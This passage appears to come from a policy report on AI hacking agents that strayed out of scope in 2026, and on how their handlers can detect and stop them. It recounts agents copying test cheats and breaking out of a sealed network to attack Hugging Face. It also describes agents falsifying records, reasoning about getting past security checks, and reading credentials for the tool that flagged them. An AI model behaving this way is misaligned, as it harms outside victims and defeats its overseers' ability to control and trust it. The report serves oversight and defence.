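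Some of the cheating was copied. Showing lone agents a working cheat, without saying who had written it, raised the number that cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. What agents were told about a cheat also mattered. Among agents shown the same cheat, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

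Nobody in authority had accepted the attack on Hugging Face, so the closest comparison is an experiment in which the agents had no labels. Vaid put one agent that always cheated into networks of 256, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, and 2% of the others did. When the networks moved on to a new problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The example had a strong influence only while the agents could see it, which is somewhat reassuring for a handler who can separate the agents.

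These effects are large, but cheating on a programming test harms no outsider, and an agent that copies a few lines of code might still refuse to attack a company. Models also differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It also never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's simulated challenges. However, it may have recognised both the experiments and the challenges as tests.

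METR found that some of OpenAI's agents, besides copying, put their own tasks at risk to help the others learn about the scorer. One promised to take part in an experiment that would probably ruin its run, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, and the first agent's reasoning ends with a decision to go ahead. It had written earlier, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." An agent's persistence on its own task cannot explain this behavior. Many of the volunteers thought their own chances were already gone, so they may have felt they were giving up little. The agent that invented one such experiment withdrew from it minutes before submitting its own answer, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

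Working in a group can also make each agent feel less responsible. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, each made up of a manager who divided the work and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

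With a model called Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and small for two other models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Giving one agent explicit responsibility for safety closed much of the gap, which supports this explanation. But the model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its judgments. The link between these behaviours and the outcome was also much weaker on a second task, building a news recommender.

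Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and no hacking tasks. Their teams also failed in nearly the opposite way to OpenAI's agents, by keeping too strictly to their assigned parts. The study therefore helps explain why nobody on OpenAI's message board raised the alarm, more than why the agents attacked. But a lone agent can also fail to raise the alarm. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were each working alone when they attacked real companies, and neither alerted Anthropic.

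Influence from other agents can't explain every case. Agents in Irregular's tests strayed without any reported contact with others, and the agent that started OpenAI's main message board was looking for ways to cheat before it contacted any other agent.

### Bad containment or bad conduct

Some security practitioners think the agents' behavior needs little explanation, because a hacking agent looks for any way in and somebody had left one open. Willison found AISI's incident unsurprising for this reason, and Anthropic wrote in July that Claude had done what these exercises train human experts to do. On this view, the remedy is to build better tests. AISI now says that good containment should not rely on a model choosing to respect its limits.

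Alignment researchers reply that an agent that knows an act is out of scope and does it anyway is itself flawed, whatever the state of the network. OpenAI accepts this for the Hugging Face attack, describing its models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

The containment argument is a full explanation only if the agent had no clear limit or its handler had misled it, and if any capable model would have done the same. The tests at Irregular come closest to meeting these conditions, because the developers had told the agents that they had no internet access and Anthropic had set no limit on where to look for the flag. But even those tests fail the last condition, because Mythos 5.1 held back far more often than Opus 4.7 when Anthropic put it in the same position. Human testers also learn to look for any way in, yet in the 40-person study only two of the 20 working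 without an agent strayed out of scope.

Showing that an agent knowingly crossed a limit requires evidence that it recognised the limit before it acted, not only when asked later. OpenAI's transcripts contain such evidence. One agent called what it had found a "massive real HF security breach artifact", considered notifying someone, and dropped the idea. The evidence is weaker for Mythos 5 at AISI, because its clearest admissions came in answer to researchers' questions.

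The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had to break out onto the internet, whereas those at Irregular had an open connection and those at AISI had permission to use one. Poor containment therefore explains less of the Hugging Face attack than of the others. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to cooperate, so one could say that the agents did what it had built them to do. That explanation would still support the alignment researchers' point, because it means OpenAI had built a model that would break out and attack.

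Much of the disagreement is over whether to ask how the attacks could have been prevented or why the agents were willing to carry them out. Better containment would probably have prevented most of these attacks, but it would not have changed what the agents were willing to do. That willingness matters wherever a handler can't isolate the network, as in a penetration test of a company's live systems.

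### What could have been foreseen

Nobody can predict what a particular agent will do. When Anthropic restarted the Opus 4.7 transcript from the same point, the agent acted against the real site in about two thirds of replays. Tests of single agents also poorly predict how groups behave. The model that cheated in 7% of runs when working alone cheated in 94% after seeing an accepted cheat. In Srinivasan and colleagues' study, Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news recommender, so even testing a team on one task may be a poor guide to how it will behave on another.

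Even rare behavior is likely to occur at least once when a laboratory runs enough agents. If one run in 10,000 ends in an attack on an outsider, and the runs are independent, a laboratory that launches 20,000 of them has about an 86% chance (1 − 0.9999^20,000) of at least one attack. That rate is about the highest consistent with Irregular's figure for its advanced simulations.

The way the agents strayed was also foreseeable. In March, Irregular had described agents that break through obstacles. ExploitGym's designers expected agents to take flags by the wrong route and had a second model check for it. In May, OpenAI's staff had seen agents leaving each other messages. AISI knew that agents try routes their operators did not intend, though it did not expect them to go after real people.

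The particular routes were much harder to guess. To predict the attack on myNetwork, AISI would have had to notice that a developer's email provider also appeared in the range's network records, and that an agent might mistake this for a connection. OpenAI could reasonably have expected an agent with an impossible exercise to look for help, but hardly to put its request in the name of a folder on a package server.

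## How handlers can detect and stop a straying agent

Handlers can't predict the route an agent will take, so they need to be able to notice when it has left its task and stop it in time. The five main ways of noticing reveal different kinds of straying.

| Means of detection | Off-target action | Overreach | Fabricated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the reported result | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
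| Reading the transcript and reasoning | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Network and system logs | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Tripwires | Only where somebody has set one | Only where somebody has set one | No |
| Reports from outsiders | Sometimes | Rarely | No |

### Checking the reported result

Handlers can catch a fabricated result most directly by testing the agent's claim against the real system, using a method the agent doesn't control. If the agent reports a working administrator password, for example, the tester can try to log in with it. Assessors in the 2025 university study rejected about a third of the agents' submissions, including some that ARTEMIS's own checking component had passed. The 44 incidents that METR had collected by May 2026 also include faked results, according to The Decoder.

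Handlers can learn little from a true result about how the agent got it. At 17:34 UTC on 19 July, an agent in OpenAI's test captured its flag with a working attack, which OpenAI describes as solving the intended challenge. A scorer that checked only the flag would have recorded a success. By then, agents in the same test had taken control of a research cluster, and staff began shutting the test down three minutes later.

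Checking the agent's claim can also repeat its offence. Suppose the garden centres' tester reads that the agent has found a working password for the delivery company. Trying the password would show whether the claim is true, but would also be a second break-in at a company that never agreed to a test. The tester has to ask the delivery company or leave the claim unconfirmed.

This mainly takes staff time, and on a well-maintained network staff spend much of that time on false claims, because there are few real weaknesses to find.

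### Reading the transcript

A transcript can reveal all three forms of divergence because it contains the agent's commands, their outputs and its reasoning. Anthropic found its first three break-ins this way within a day of starting to look, but the earliest had happened in April. Before that search, the company had generally run automated reviews only after test runs ended, and only on a sample of the transcripts, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

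Sampling works badly for rare events. The three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. If a reviewer reads a random share *p* of the transcripts, the chance of picking at least one of those six is

1 − (1 − *p*)^6,

which is about 6% for a 1% sample and 47% for a 10% sample. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its sample. To find a handful of bad runs reliably, a handler has to look at nearly all of them.

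The agent's reasoning is often the most useful part of the transcript, since the same command can be proper or improper depending on what the agent thinks it is attacking. METR found that OpenAI's agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, even though anyone with the full transcript could read it. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that the agents may have learnt not to worry about graders reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on it.

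Developers can lose this advantage by accident. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write such reasoning and leave out the rest. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had found that faulty settings had caused a fraction of its training runs to use the model's reasoning.

Sincere reasoning can also mislead a reader, as Mythos 5's talk of a simulation misled Anthropic's staff and a monitor. A handler could give one monitor the agent's reasoning and withhold it from another, then read the cases where they disagree. This would take more computing. It would probably also take more staff time, because a monitor without the reasoning will sometimes flag harmless actions.

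### Models that watch other models

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of long transcripts, so handlers increasingly have another model read them first. It is hard to say how reliable this is, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a rate of missed cases or false alarms in its account of the monitors it introduced after July.

Outside testers have found gaps in both companies' systems. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had found several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In October it reported a similar result for OpenAI, after two people had worked for three weeks. People trying to beat a monitor test it harder than an agent that strays while trying to finish an exercise, so these results don't show what share of straying agents a monitor would miss.

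OpenAI's agents sometimes treated security checks as obstacles, which is still worrying. METR found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. In the cases METR saw, the agents were usually dealing with a check that blocked their next step, and there was little sign of longer-term plans to stay hidden. METR has since argued that developers should protect the tools they use to observe agents as carefully as any other critical security system.

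Monitors also raise false alarms. When METR had a model search all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human, it flagged ten, and only three to six were real. People can easily check ten cases, but with the same error rate, checking ten thousand would be a serious burden.

Staff can also overrule a monitor that is right. Anthropic uses monitors to find training exercises that are broken or reward cheating. In some cases human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so the faulty exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. Those warnings weren't about attacks, but a security team with a long queue of alerts could easily make the same mistake.

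Another risk of using a monitor during training is that a model penalized whenever the monitor catches it may learn to evade the monitor. Anthropic says it modified the version of the monitor it uses in training to avoid creating that incentive.

### Network and system logs

Network logs are good for spotting off-target actions because a handler doesn't have to work out what the agent was thinking. If a test should involve only eleven address ranges, any traffic to a twelfth is worth investigating. AISI caught its agent through a type of traffic that its test machines had no reason to send.

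Anthropic missed an even plainer sign. After its research model lost its own target, the model scanned roughly 9,000 others from a network that both Anthropic and Irregular thought was sealed. An alarm on any outside connection could have gone off when the model reached the first of those targets. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed the network logs more thoroughly.

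Logs are less useful where the handler permits a lot of traffic. Scanning is normal in a hacking test, for example, and a package server is supposed to fetch files from outside. Overreach against the right target is even harder to detect, because reading one customer record and copying 60,000 may involve the same login and database. The amount of data leaving the machine can reveal the copying, and OpenAI is adding alarms for unusual volumes.

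Handlers can also use system logs to detect a false report. If the agent claims to have logged in to the web shop as its administrator, the tester would need the garden centres to look for that login in the shop's records. A missing entry is only a reason to check further, because a clever enough break-in might not leave an ordinary login record.

All of this assumes the agent can't change the logs. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the tool that had flagged them. The usual precaution is to copy each log entry immediately to a separate machine where the agent has no account. This requires storage and some engineering, and somebody still has to read the copies.

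### Tripwires

A tripwire is a decoy, such as a fake password or an unused machine, that no one needs to touch for legitimate work. Any use of it raises an alarm. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems.

Decoys are harder to use in a hacking test than in an office, because the handler has told the agent to hunt for passwords. An obedient agent would set off any decoy within its scope. The decoy therefore has to represent something outside the scope, and it should set off the alarm only when the agent uses it, not when the agent finds it. The garden centres' tester could leave a fake login for the delivery company on the shop's server, leading to a machine the tester controls. An agent that tried the login would show that it was willing to go outside its scope, without harming the delivery company.

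No handler's tripwire exposed any of the cases from 2025 and 2026, so there is no good evidence of how many straying agents tripwires would catch. The best evidence of how they work in practice comes from OpenAI's agents, which built some themselves. The agents wanted to know when the scorer read a certain file after an agent had submitted its answer. Several early versions gave false alarms because the agents had accessed the file themselves, and the agents had to apologise on the message board. A few later versions worked, though most of these showed only that something had read the file.

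A tripwire also covers only the place where somebody put it, so an agent that goes straight to a real company will never touch the decoy. An agent that recognises a decoy may also conclude that everything around it is staged, a belief that handlers should especially avoid encouraging in an agent like Mythos 5.

### Reports from outsiders

The victim of an off-target action may notice it before the handler does, but can seldom tell whose agent it was, and so may never be able to warn anyone who could stop the agent. For example, PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package that Mythos 5 had published, but Anthropic didn't discover the incident until its own review, and then told PyPI about it.

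On 10 July, the day before the break-in, Hugging Face blocked some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server, according to METR. Such a block stops the request but doesn't alert the person running the agent. When Hugging Face contacted Modal on 13 July to shut the agents out of the customer's application there, it had not yet identified OpenAI as the source.

Many victims notice nothing. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had detected its break-in. Outsiders are also unlikely to report overreach or a fabricated result, since they don't know what the agent was allowed to do or what it told its handler.

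A handler who gets a warning from an outsider should ask for copies of what the outsider saw. AISI reports that when people challenged the malicious pull request, the agent in its test edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so anyone who checked later could have found a less suspicious record than the original.

Handlers could make themselves easier to find by running tests from fixed addresses and publishing a contact who answers at weekends. This would make the tests somewhat less realistic, since a defender who knows that traffic comes from a test may respond differently.

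### What a delay costs

At 16:07 UTC on 11 July, an agent ran its first commands on a Hugging Face machine. In under 13 hours, agents had administrator-level access in several of the company's clusters. OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, 188 hours after the first command and about 14 times as long as the agents had needed to gain that access. At AISI, up to three days passed between the first unsanctioned action and the alert, enough time for five such attacks at the same speed.

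If OpenAI had instead reviewed every transcript at 09:00 each day, the first review after the agents began running commands would have been on 12 July, about four hours too late to keep them from becoming administrators. This would have been partly bad luck. If an attack starts at a random time, the next daily review has a 13/24 (54%) chance of coming within 13 hours, the time these agents took to become administrators. If staff then need four hours to understand the transcripts and act, their chance of being in time falls to 9/24 (38%).

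OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, a system pages them at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. The table applies this one-hour limit to the attack on Hugging Face, on the generous assumption that a monitor detects each event immediately.

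| Response | Agents stop at | What they have done by then |
|---|---|---|
| One hour after a Hugging Face server first discloses its files | 05:38, 11 July | Shared live credentials, but run no commands on Hugging Face's machines |
| One hour after the first command | 17:07, 11 July | Run commands on at least one worker |
| Daily review at 09:00 | 09:00, 12 July, at the earliest | Gained administrator-level access in several clusters |
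| What happened | From 17:37, 19 July | Finished with Hugging Face and taken over an OpenAI research cluster |

Even the fastest response would have been too late to protect the credentials, which an agent posted on the message board at 05:04, only 26 minutes after the server disclosed its files. But it would have prevented the takeover of the clusters if it had stopped every agent that had read the post.

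Stopping a straying agent early also matters because its later actions build on its earlier ones. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about automated incident response, says that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the situation by acting on it.

OpenAI hasn't published how often it meets its goal. On 19 July, staff already had an alert but took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. Under the new rule, if a monitor wrongly flagged 200 agents in a large test and each alarm took one person the full 30 minutes, staff would spend 100 hours on false alarms. OpenAI would also have to pause part of the test whenever staff couldn't decide in time.

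### Limits on what the agent can reach

A network that allows traffic only to listed addresses prevents an agent from attacking strangers' systems, whatever the agent believes about them. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run hacking tests without internet access by default, and to confirm before every test that the network is sealed. It also asks them to have the model try to break out first, under close human supervision.

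Any connection the handler leaves open can give an agent a way out. In July, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection but got out through the package server. OpenAI now puts high-risk work behind two separate layers of network controls, so the agents stay contained if one layer fails.

In a commercial test, an agent may also stray through the client's own connections. The tester can block traffic from the agent's machine to the delivery company, but the web shop's server has to exchange data with the delivery company to do business. An agent that takes over that server may be able to reach the delivery company from there. Closing the connection would make the test safer, but it would also stop the client's deliveries.

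The main drawback for laboratories is that tests on a sealed network are less realistic. Staff can put copies of the tools that agents need inside the network, but they can't easily reproduce everything an attacker might look up, so a test may underestimate what a model could do for a criminal. AISI is building finer controls as a compromise, and staff will now have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

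### Approval of selected steps

The handler can also make the agent wait for permission before certain actions. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions before it turned to the real company. At two minutes per approval, a person would have needed 60 hours to approve them all, but only 72 minutes to approve one in 50. So the handler has to choose carefully which actions need approval. Sensible choices would be contacting a new address for the first time, using a password the agent has found, copying data in bulk, and sending any message to a person.

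The approver needs to see the actual command or address beside the list of permitted targets. An approver who sees only the agent's description is relying on the agent they are supposed to be checking. Having a person in charge doesn't guarantee that the work stays in scope, since one tester in the 40-person study picked an out-of-scope network from the agent's list of suggestions. People also tire of approval prompts, and some turn them off, as the operator in the Thai case did.

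A model can do some of this work faster. Anthropic has built a classifier for its hacking tests that looks for attempts to break out of the test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any action it flags before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This saves staff time, but every false alarm ends a run, and some of those runs may be the most informative in a test of hacking skill.

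### Prohibitions and the hundredfold reduction

Telling the agent what it may not do takes almost no effort, though it worked more reliably on Opus 4.7 than on Mythos 5. Anthropic now advises testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims such as "You do not have internet access". The claim may be false, and an agent that believes the claim has reason to think any website it reaches is fake. The instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the network.

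A prohibition can cause trouble if it rules out the only solution, as AISI's mistaken prompt did. AISI and Anthropic now want testers to confirm that each exercise is solvable. This is slow for hard exercises, because testers may have to find a solution to prove that one exists.

OpenAI has the most striking evidence that instructions and software can help. After the attack on Hugging Face, it built a test of how often a model tries to compromise out-of-scope systems while working on ExploitGym. It compared the short, generic instructions it uses for research models with the harness and instructions it gives customers, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, the customer version could reduce the tendency more than a hundredfold, to under 1% of its former level. (One passage of OpenAI's report attributes this to the ChatGPT harness, and another to the one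 for Codex, its programming agent.)

If the result holds up, OpenAI could have made the July attack much less likely with very little effort. But OpenAI doesn't say which model it tested, how many runs it did, or how often the model strayed under the generic instructions. Very low rates take many runs to measure. Even if half of the agents strayed under the generic instructions, a hundredfold reduction would mean a rate below 0.5%, and OpenAI would need about 600 runs without an incident to be reasonably confident of that.

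A hundredfold reduction might also leave too many straying agents. If one agent in five strayed under the generic instructions, one in 500 would still stray with the customer version. In a test with 20,000 agents, 40 would stray. In July, one agent with a working method was enough to attract hundreds of others. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents in its new test could find one another's messages.

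The harness and the instructions changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. The model may also have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, as some of Anthropic's newer models may have done in AISI's experiments.

OpenAI doesn't report whether the agents still solved as many exercises. A model that becomes cautious about all hacking would stray less and also score lower. That would be fine for most customers, but a test meant to measure the most a model can do would then underestimate it.

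### Stopping one run, or all of them

An alert is of little use unless the person who receives it has the authority to stop the run. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. Under OpenAI's new procedure, the people who receive a page can end the experiment themselves, and they need a good reason to let it continue. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test if nobody answers the page.

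The agent also needs a way to end the run itself. In January, the early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to end its run, but a fault in the harness kept it going. Testing the stop command before a run would take a few minutes.

A handler has to stop related runs and remove what the agents left behind, because ending one run doesn't help much if other agents have the same stolen keys. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left on the package server and used them to regain administrator access. The next day, OpenAI's staff deleted 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 folders that the agents had used for messages.

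Stopping all related runs requires a reliable list of them. OpenAI seems to have lacked one, since it was still finding copies of the research model nine days later. It is now developing a tool that can find and halt tests based on the kind of agent, task or workload.

Such a tool will mostly interrupt agents that are doing nothing wrong. AISI found unsanctioned internet activity in only 10 of its 122 runs. Some of the runs that Anthropic later investigated had lasted more than a day, so ending a run over a false alarm could waste a lot of computing. Pausing the run wastes less if the harness can save the agent's state, but a target that keeps running may change or shut down during the pause.

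The longer interruptions come afterwards, while the handler repairs the test. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. It kept outside tests of unreleased models paused for "several weeks", Reuters reports, but resumed internal tests sooner. It also paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, and some still needed a manual review at the end of August.

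Prevention also takes many engineers away from other work. Months before the break-ins came to light, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had paused most new product features. Anthropic says it overlooked tests of its models in that effort, especially tests run by outside companies.

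## What would be harder to see in a live operation

Governments have published almost nothing about whether their own hacking agents stray. The best-documented cases come from laboratories that disclosed their own tests and from companies that caught or studied somebody else's agent. Among state-linked operations, the clearest published account of an agent's false reports is from the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic could describe those reports because the spies used its service. A state that runs a model on its own machines would leave no such records with an outside company, so the lack of public cases is not evidence that state agents behave well.

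### What states are known to be doing

Knowing who has access to a model reveals little about what an agent did with it. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency (NSA) to help it use and adapt Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware, the newspaper's sources did not know whether the engineers were assisting in live operations. The work went ahead although the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" (Curry, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*). Later that month DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that some of the agency no longer had the model.

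*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that US Army Cyber Command sent to potential contractors about a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. Its agents would move through an adversary's systems on their own and "neutralize" targets, which could mean temporarily disabling or deleting them. Biddle quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, who calls this "incredibly dangerous" and says that AI systems have knowingly attacked unintended targets. Krueger founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, but the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack support his claim about unintended targets.

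Even when a victim discloses an attack, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the agent strayed. In August, Taiwan disclosed an AI-assisted attack with suspected links to China. According to Just Security, the Israeli company Dream found that agents had moved on from government systems to the government's IT suppliers. The attackers may have planned this, or the agents may have done it without being told to, and probably only the attackers know which.

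If a state's agent did stray, its handlers would probably find it harder to notice than a laboratory would, because they don't control the target's network, may have little contact with the agent, hear nothing from its victims, and may be unable to call it back. Each of these points has a reply, though some replies are better than others.

### Somebody else's network

AISI could isolate its test machines within an hour because it owned them. A state's hackers own neither the target's machines nor its logs. If the agent reports that it deleted one server, its handlers can't ask the target's administrator whether anything else is missing. They also may not know who owns each machine. A ministry's network might include a payroll contractor's server, and the server's address might not show that.

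A narrow target list helps here. The Just Security article proposes that AI operations target only groups where the benefit clearly outweighs the risks, including the risk that the agent fails. A short list is also easier to enforce, because a filter on the handlers' side can block every other address. But, as with the garden centres' server and the delivery company, the filter can't control where the agent goes from a machine it has taken over. Handlers could anticipate many of a target's onward connections after studying it for years, but not after a week.

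### Little contact with the agent

Every message between an agent and its handlers gives defenders something to notice, so Ee, Rosen and colleagues expect future agents to work for long periods on their own (*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, May 2026). In another report from the same think tank, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe agents that could sort stolen data inside the victim's network and send back only what matters. The handlers would then get the agent's selection without the data it came from, and could hardly tell whether the agent had invented something or left something out.

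How much handlers can see depends on where the model runs. In the espionage campaign, Claude ran on Anthropic's systems, where every request could be recorded. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recount that in 2025 Russian state-sponsored hackers used LAMEHUG, a program that got its commands from a language model during attacks on Ukrainian targets. Handlers who host the model themselves can keep a full transcript, but they would lose it if they used a model small enough to run inside the victim's network and ran it there.

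Handlers could still require such an agent to stop at set points and wait for approval. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* notes that the people behind the espionage campaign reviewed Claude's findings and approved further actions. They did so only a handful of times per target. Six approvals, for example, would need only six exchanges of messages, which even cautious handlers might accept.

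An agent can do a lot between messages. Ee and colleagues cite an industry average of about 48 minutes for an intruder to get from the first machine to a second. An agent that kept up that pace and checked in once a day could enter 30 machines between messages. A short message also has room only for the agent's own account, not for the tool outputs that might contradict it. Handlers who want the outputs have to accept more traffic and a higher risk that the target notices.

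### Victims who call somebody else

Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI got in touch the next day, before it knew that its own agents were responsible. A state can't count on that kind of contact with a victim. If its agent hits a hospital by mistake, the hospital will call its own government, which may blame a different country. The state that sent the agent will rarely want to correct that error.

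Intelligence agencies are used to working without complaints from victims, since the victims of their human hackers have never contacted them either. They have other ways to find out what went wrong, including reading published threat research and spying on the victim's investigation. They also have long experience of people who stray from their task. Ee and colleagues mention APT41, a Chinese contractor group whose members attacked video game companies with ransomware in their spare time, for their own profit.

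That experience only partly applies to agents. An agency can question human hackers afterwards and punish them, and most people know they could lose their job over an unauthorised attack. It can question an agent too, but Anthropic's work on Mythos 5 shows that the answers may reveal little. Agents that run on the same model may also share the same faults, so replacing one with another may not solve the problem.

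### An agent beyond recall

If an agent's model runs on its handlers' own servers, they can stop the agent by switching the model off. An agent that carries its model with it is much harder to stop, especially if it has copied itself. Ee and colleagues discuss two kinds of kill switch for this case. Handlers could give the agent a hidden trigger that only they know about, or send a second model along to watch the agent and shut it down if it behaves oddly.

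Both ideas are unproven. The handlers would have to get a hidden trigger to the agent without revealing themselves, and an enemy who discovered it could use it too. A travelling monitor can't consult a person, so Ee and colleagues want it to shut the agent down when in doubt, even if this makes operations fail. The monitor might also side with the agent, as METR's AI analysts tended to do with the agents they read about. Ee and colleagues suggest building the monitor from a separate model, which should reduce this risk.

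Rehearsing on a copy of the target would expose some of these problems, because handlers could see whether the agent keeps to its limits and stops when told. This would probably have caught the broken stop command in Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6. Rehearsal is less reliable for measuring restraint, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Worse, an agent that has practised on a copy might mistake the real network for another copy, much as Mythos 5 mistook the internet for a simulation.

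Accidents can also happen during rehearsals. In an invented scenario in Ee and colleagues' report, an agent escapes from a classified test one Friday afternoon in 2029, and nobody notices for many hours. Two months after the report appeared, OpenAI's agents got out of a test, and it took 11 days for an alert to reach staff.

### Stuxnet and NotPetya

States have released self-spreading programs before, and some spread far beyond their intended targets. Stuxnet, a worm aimed at Iranian nuclear facilities, infected computers in several other countries. NotPetya, which Russia launched against Ukraine in 2017, caused billions of dollars of damage worldwide. Ee and colleagues cite both as precedents for losing control of an agent.

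The comparison is useful but inexact. Each worm followed fixed rules for spreading that let it reach computers its makers had no interest in, and a careful reader of the code could have foreseen much of this. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that a worm also uses the same methods on every machine, so a single patch or detection rule can stop all the copies at once.

An agent can change course at any step. Its handlers might see it follow a correct target list in ten rehearsals, then go through an uninvolved party's system on the eleventh attempt because it has thought of a reason to. Mythos 5 did roughly this when it decided that myNetwork was connected to its exercise. Nobody could have found that decision by reading the agent's code beforehand, and another copy of the agent might have decided otherwise.

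NotPetya may not be a case of lost control. Elsewhere in their report, Ee and colleagues treat it as evidence that Russia tolerates a lot of collateral damage. If its makers didn't much care where it spread, it is evidence of their willingness to harm bystanders, but we can learn little from it about their ability to control a program.

Stuxnet had a built-in timer that made the worm erase itself in 2012. A similar timer would limit the damage from a lost agent, provided the agent couldn't alter it.

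An agent could be safer than a worm in one respect. It can read the name on a server, recognise that it belongs to a hospital and leave it alone, which NotPetya had no way to do. But this helps only as far as the model will actually stop, and how readily models stopped varied a great deal in the laboratory cases.

### What the IAPS report expects and recommends

Ee and colleagues write mainly about agents that did not yet exist at the time. They define a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent as one that plans and runs whole campaigns against well-defended networks for weeks or months without supervision. It must perform at least as well as ten experienced hackers given several months and up to $1 million, and it must sustain itself by setting up servers, obtaining money and computing power, and avoiding shutdown.

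They offer 2028 to 2030 as a rough guess for when such agents become feasible. The guess rests on the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For software work this stood at 6 hours and 34 minutes with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and had been doubling about every seven months. If an agent needs to manage a month of work, or about 192 hours, then

log₂(192 / 6.57) ≈ 4.9 doublings, and 4.9 × 7 ≈ 34 months,

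which leads to late 2028. For hacking tasks they start from 1 hour and 20 minutes in mid-2025, with a doubling time of eight months, and arrive at the spring of 2030.

The later date already looks too cautious. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 organised themselves for days without human direction. They still did not meet the definition, because the campaign lasted days rather than months and OpenAI paid for the computing.

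The report describes three ways operators could lose control. A misaligned agent sent to disrupt a foreign military network may spread to civilian systems and shut down hospitals. An enemy may take over an agent's command channel and turn the agent against its owner. Or several agents may interfere with one another in overlapping networks and cause outages that none would have caused alone.

The laboratory cases of 2026 offer plenty of evidence for misalignment, and the message board at OpenAI showed how agents can draw one another into an attack. Enemies can also take over agents. In the s1ngularity attack of 2025, Mittelsteadt and colleagues note, hackers took control of their targets' own AI agents and used them to manage the theft of data. The attacking agent in the JADEPUFFER ransomware case acted on text that somebody had planted on a server, so a defender could presumably steer an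 attacker's agent too, at least a little.

The worst accident Ee and colleagues consider is that, during a crisis, an agent strays into a military system connected to nuclear command and the other side mistakes the intrusion for preparation for a first strike. They don't expect states to escalate deliberately because of these agents. After such an accident, the handlers would have very little time to notice the intrusion and explain it, and explaining it would mean admitting to the operation.

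The report's seven recommendations cover forecasting, sharing information about incidents, research on defence, protecting essential services, controlling access to models and computing power, research on safer agents, and rules for the states that use them. Several details bear directly on handlers:

- A president or minister should authorise high-risk operations, on the basis of a written risk assessment.
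- Where an agent's job is to destroy physical systems, people should watch it throughout and be able to override it.
- Agencies should give staff a formal way to report odd behaviour, and protect those who use it.

If a state can't meet such standards, Ee and colleagues think the risk of catastrophe probably means these agents can't be justified in high-risk uses. They don't propose a ban, because they doubt that states would agree to one. Their position depends heavily on safeguards they call immature, so a state under pressure would have to decide for itself when those safeguards are good enough.

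### Private companies under the US memorandum

On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that creates a programme for private companies to hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), doesn't mention AI agents, but Just Security points out that nothing in it excludes them.

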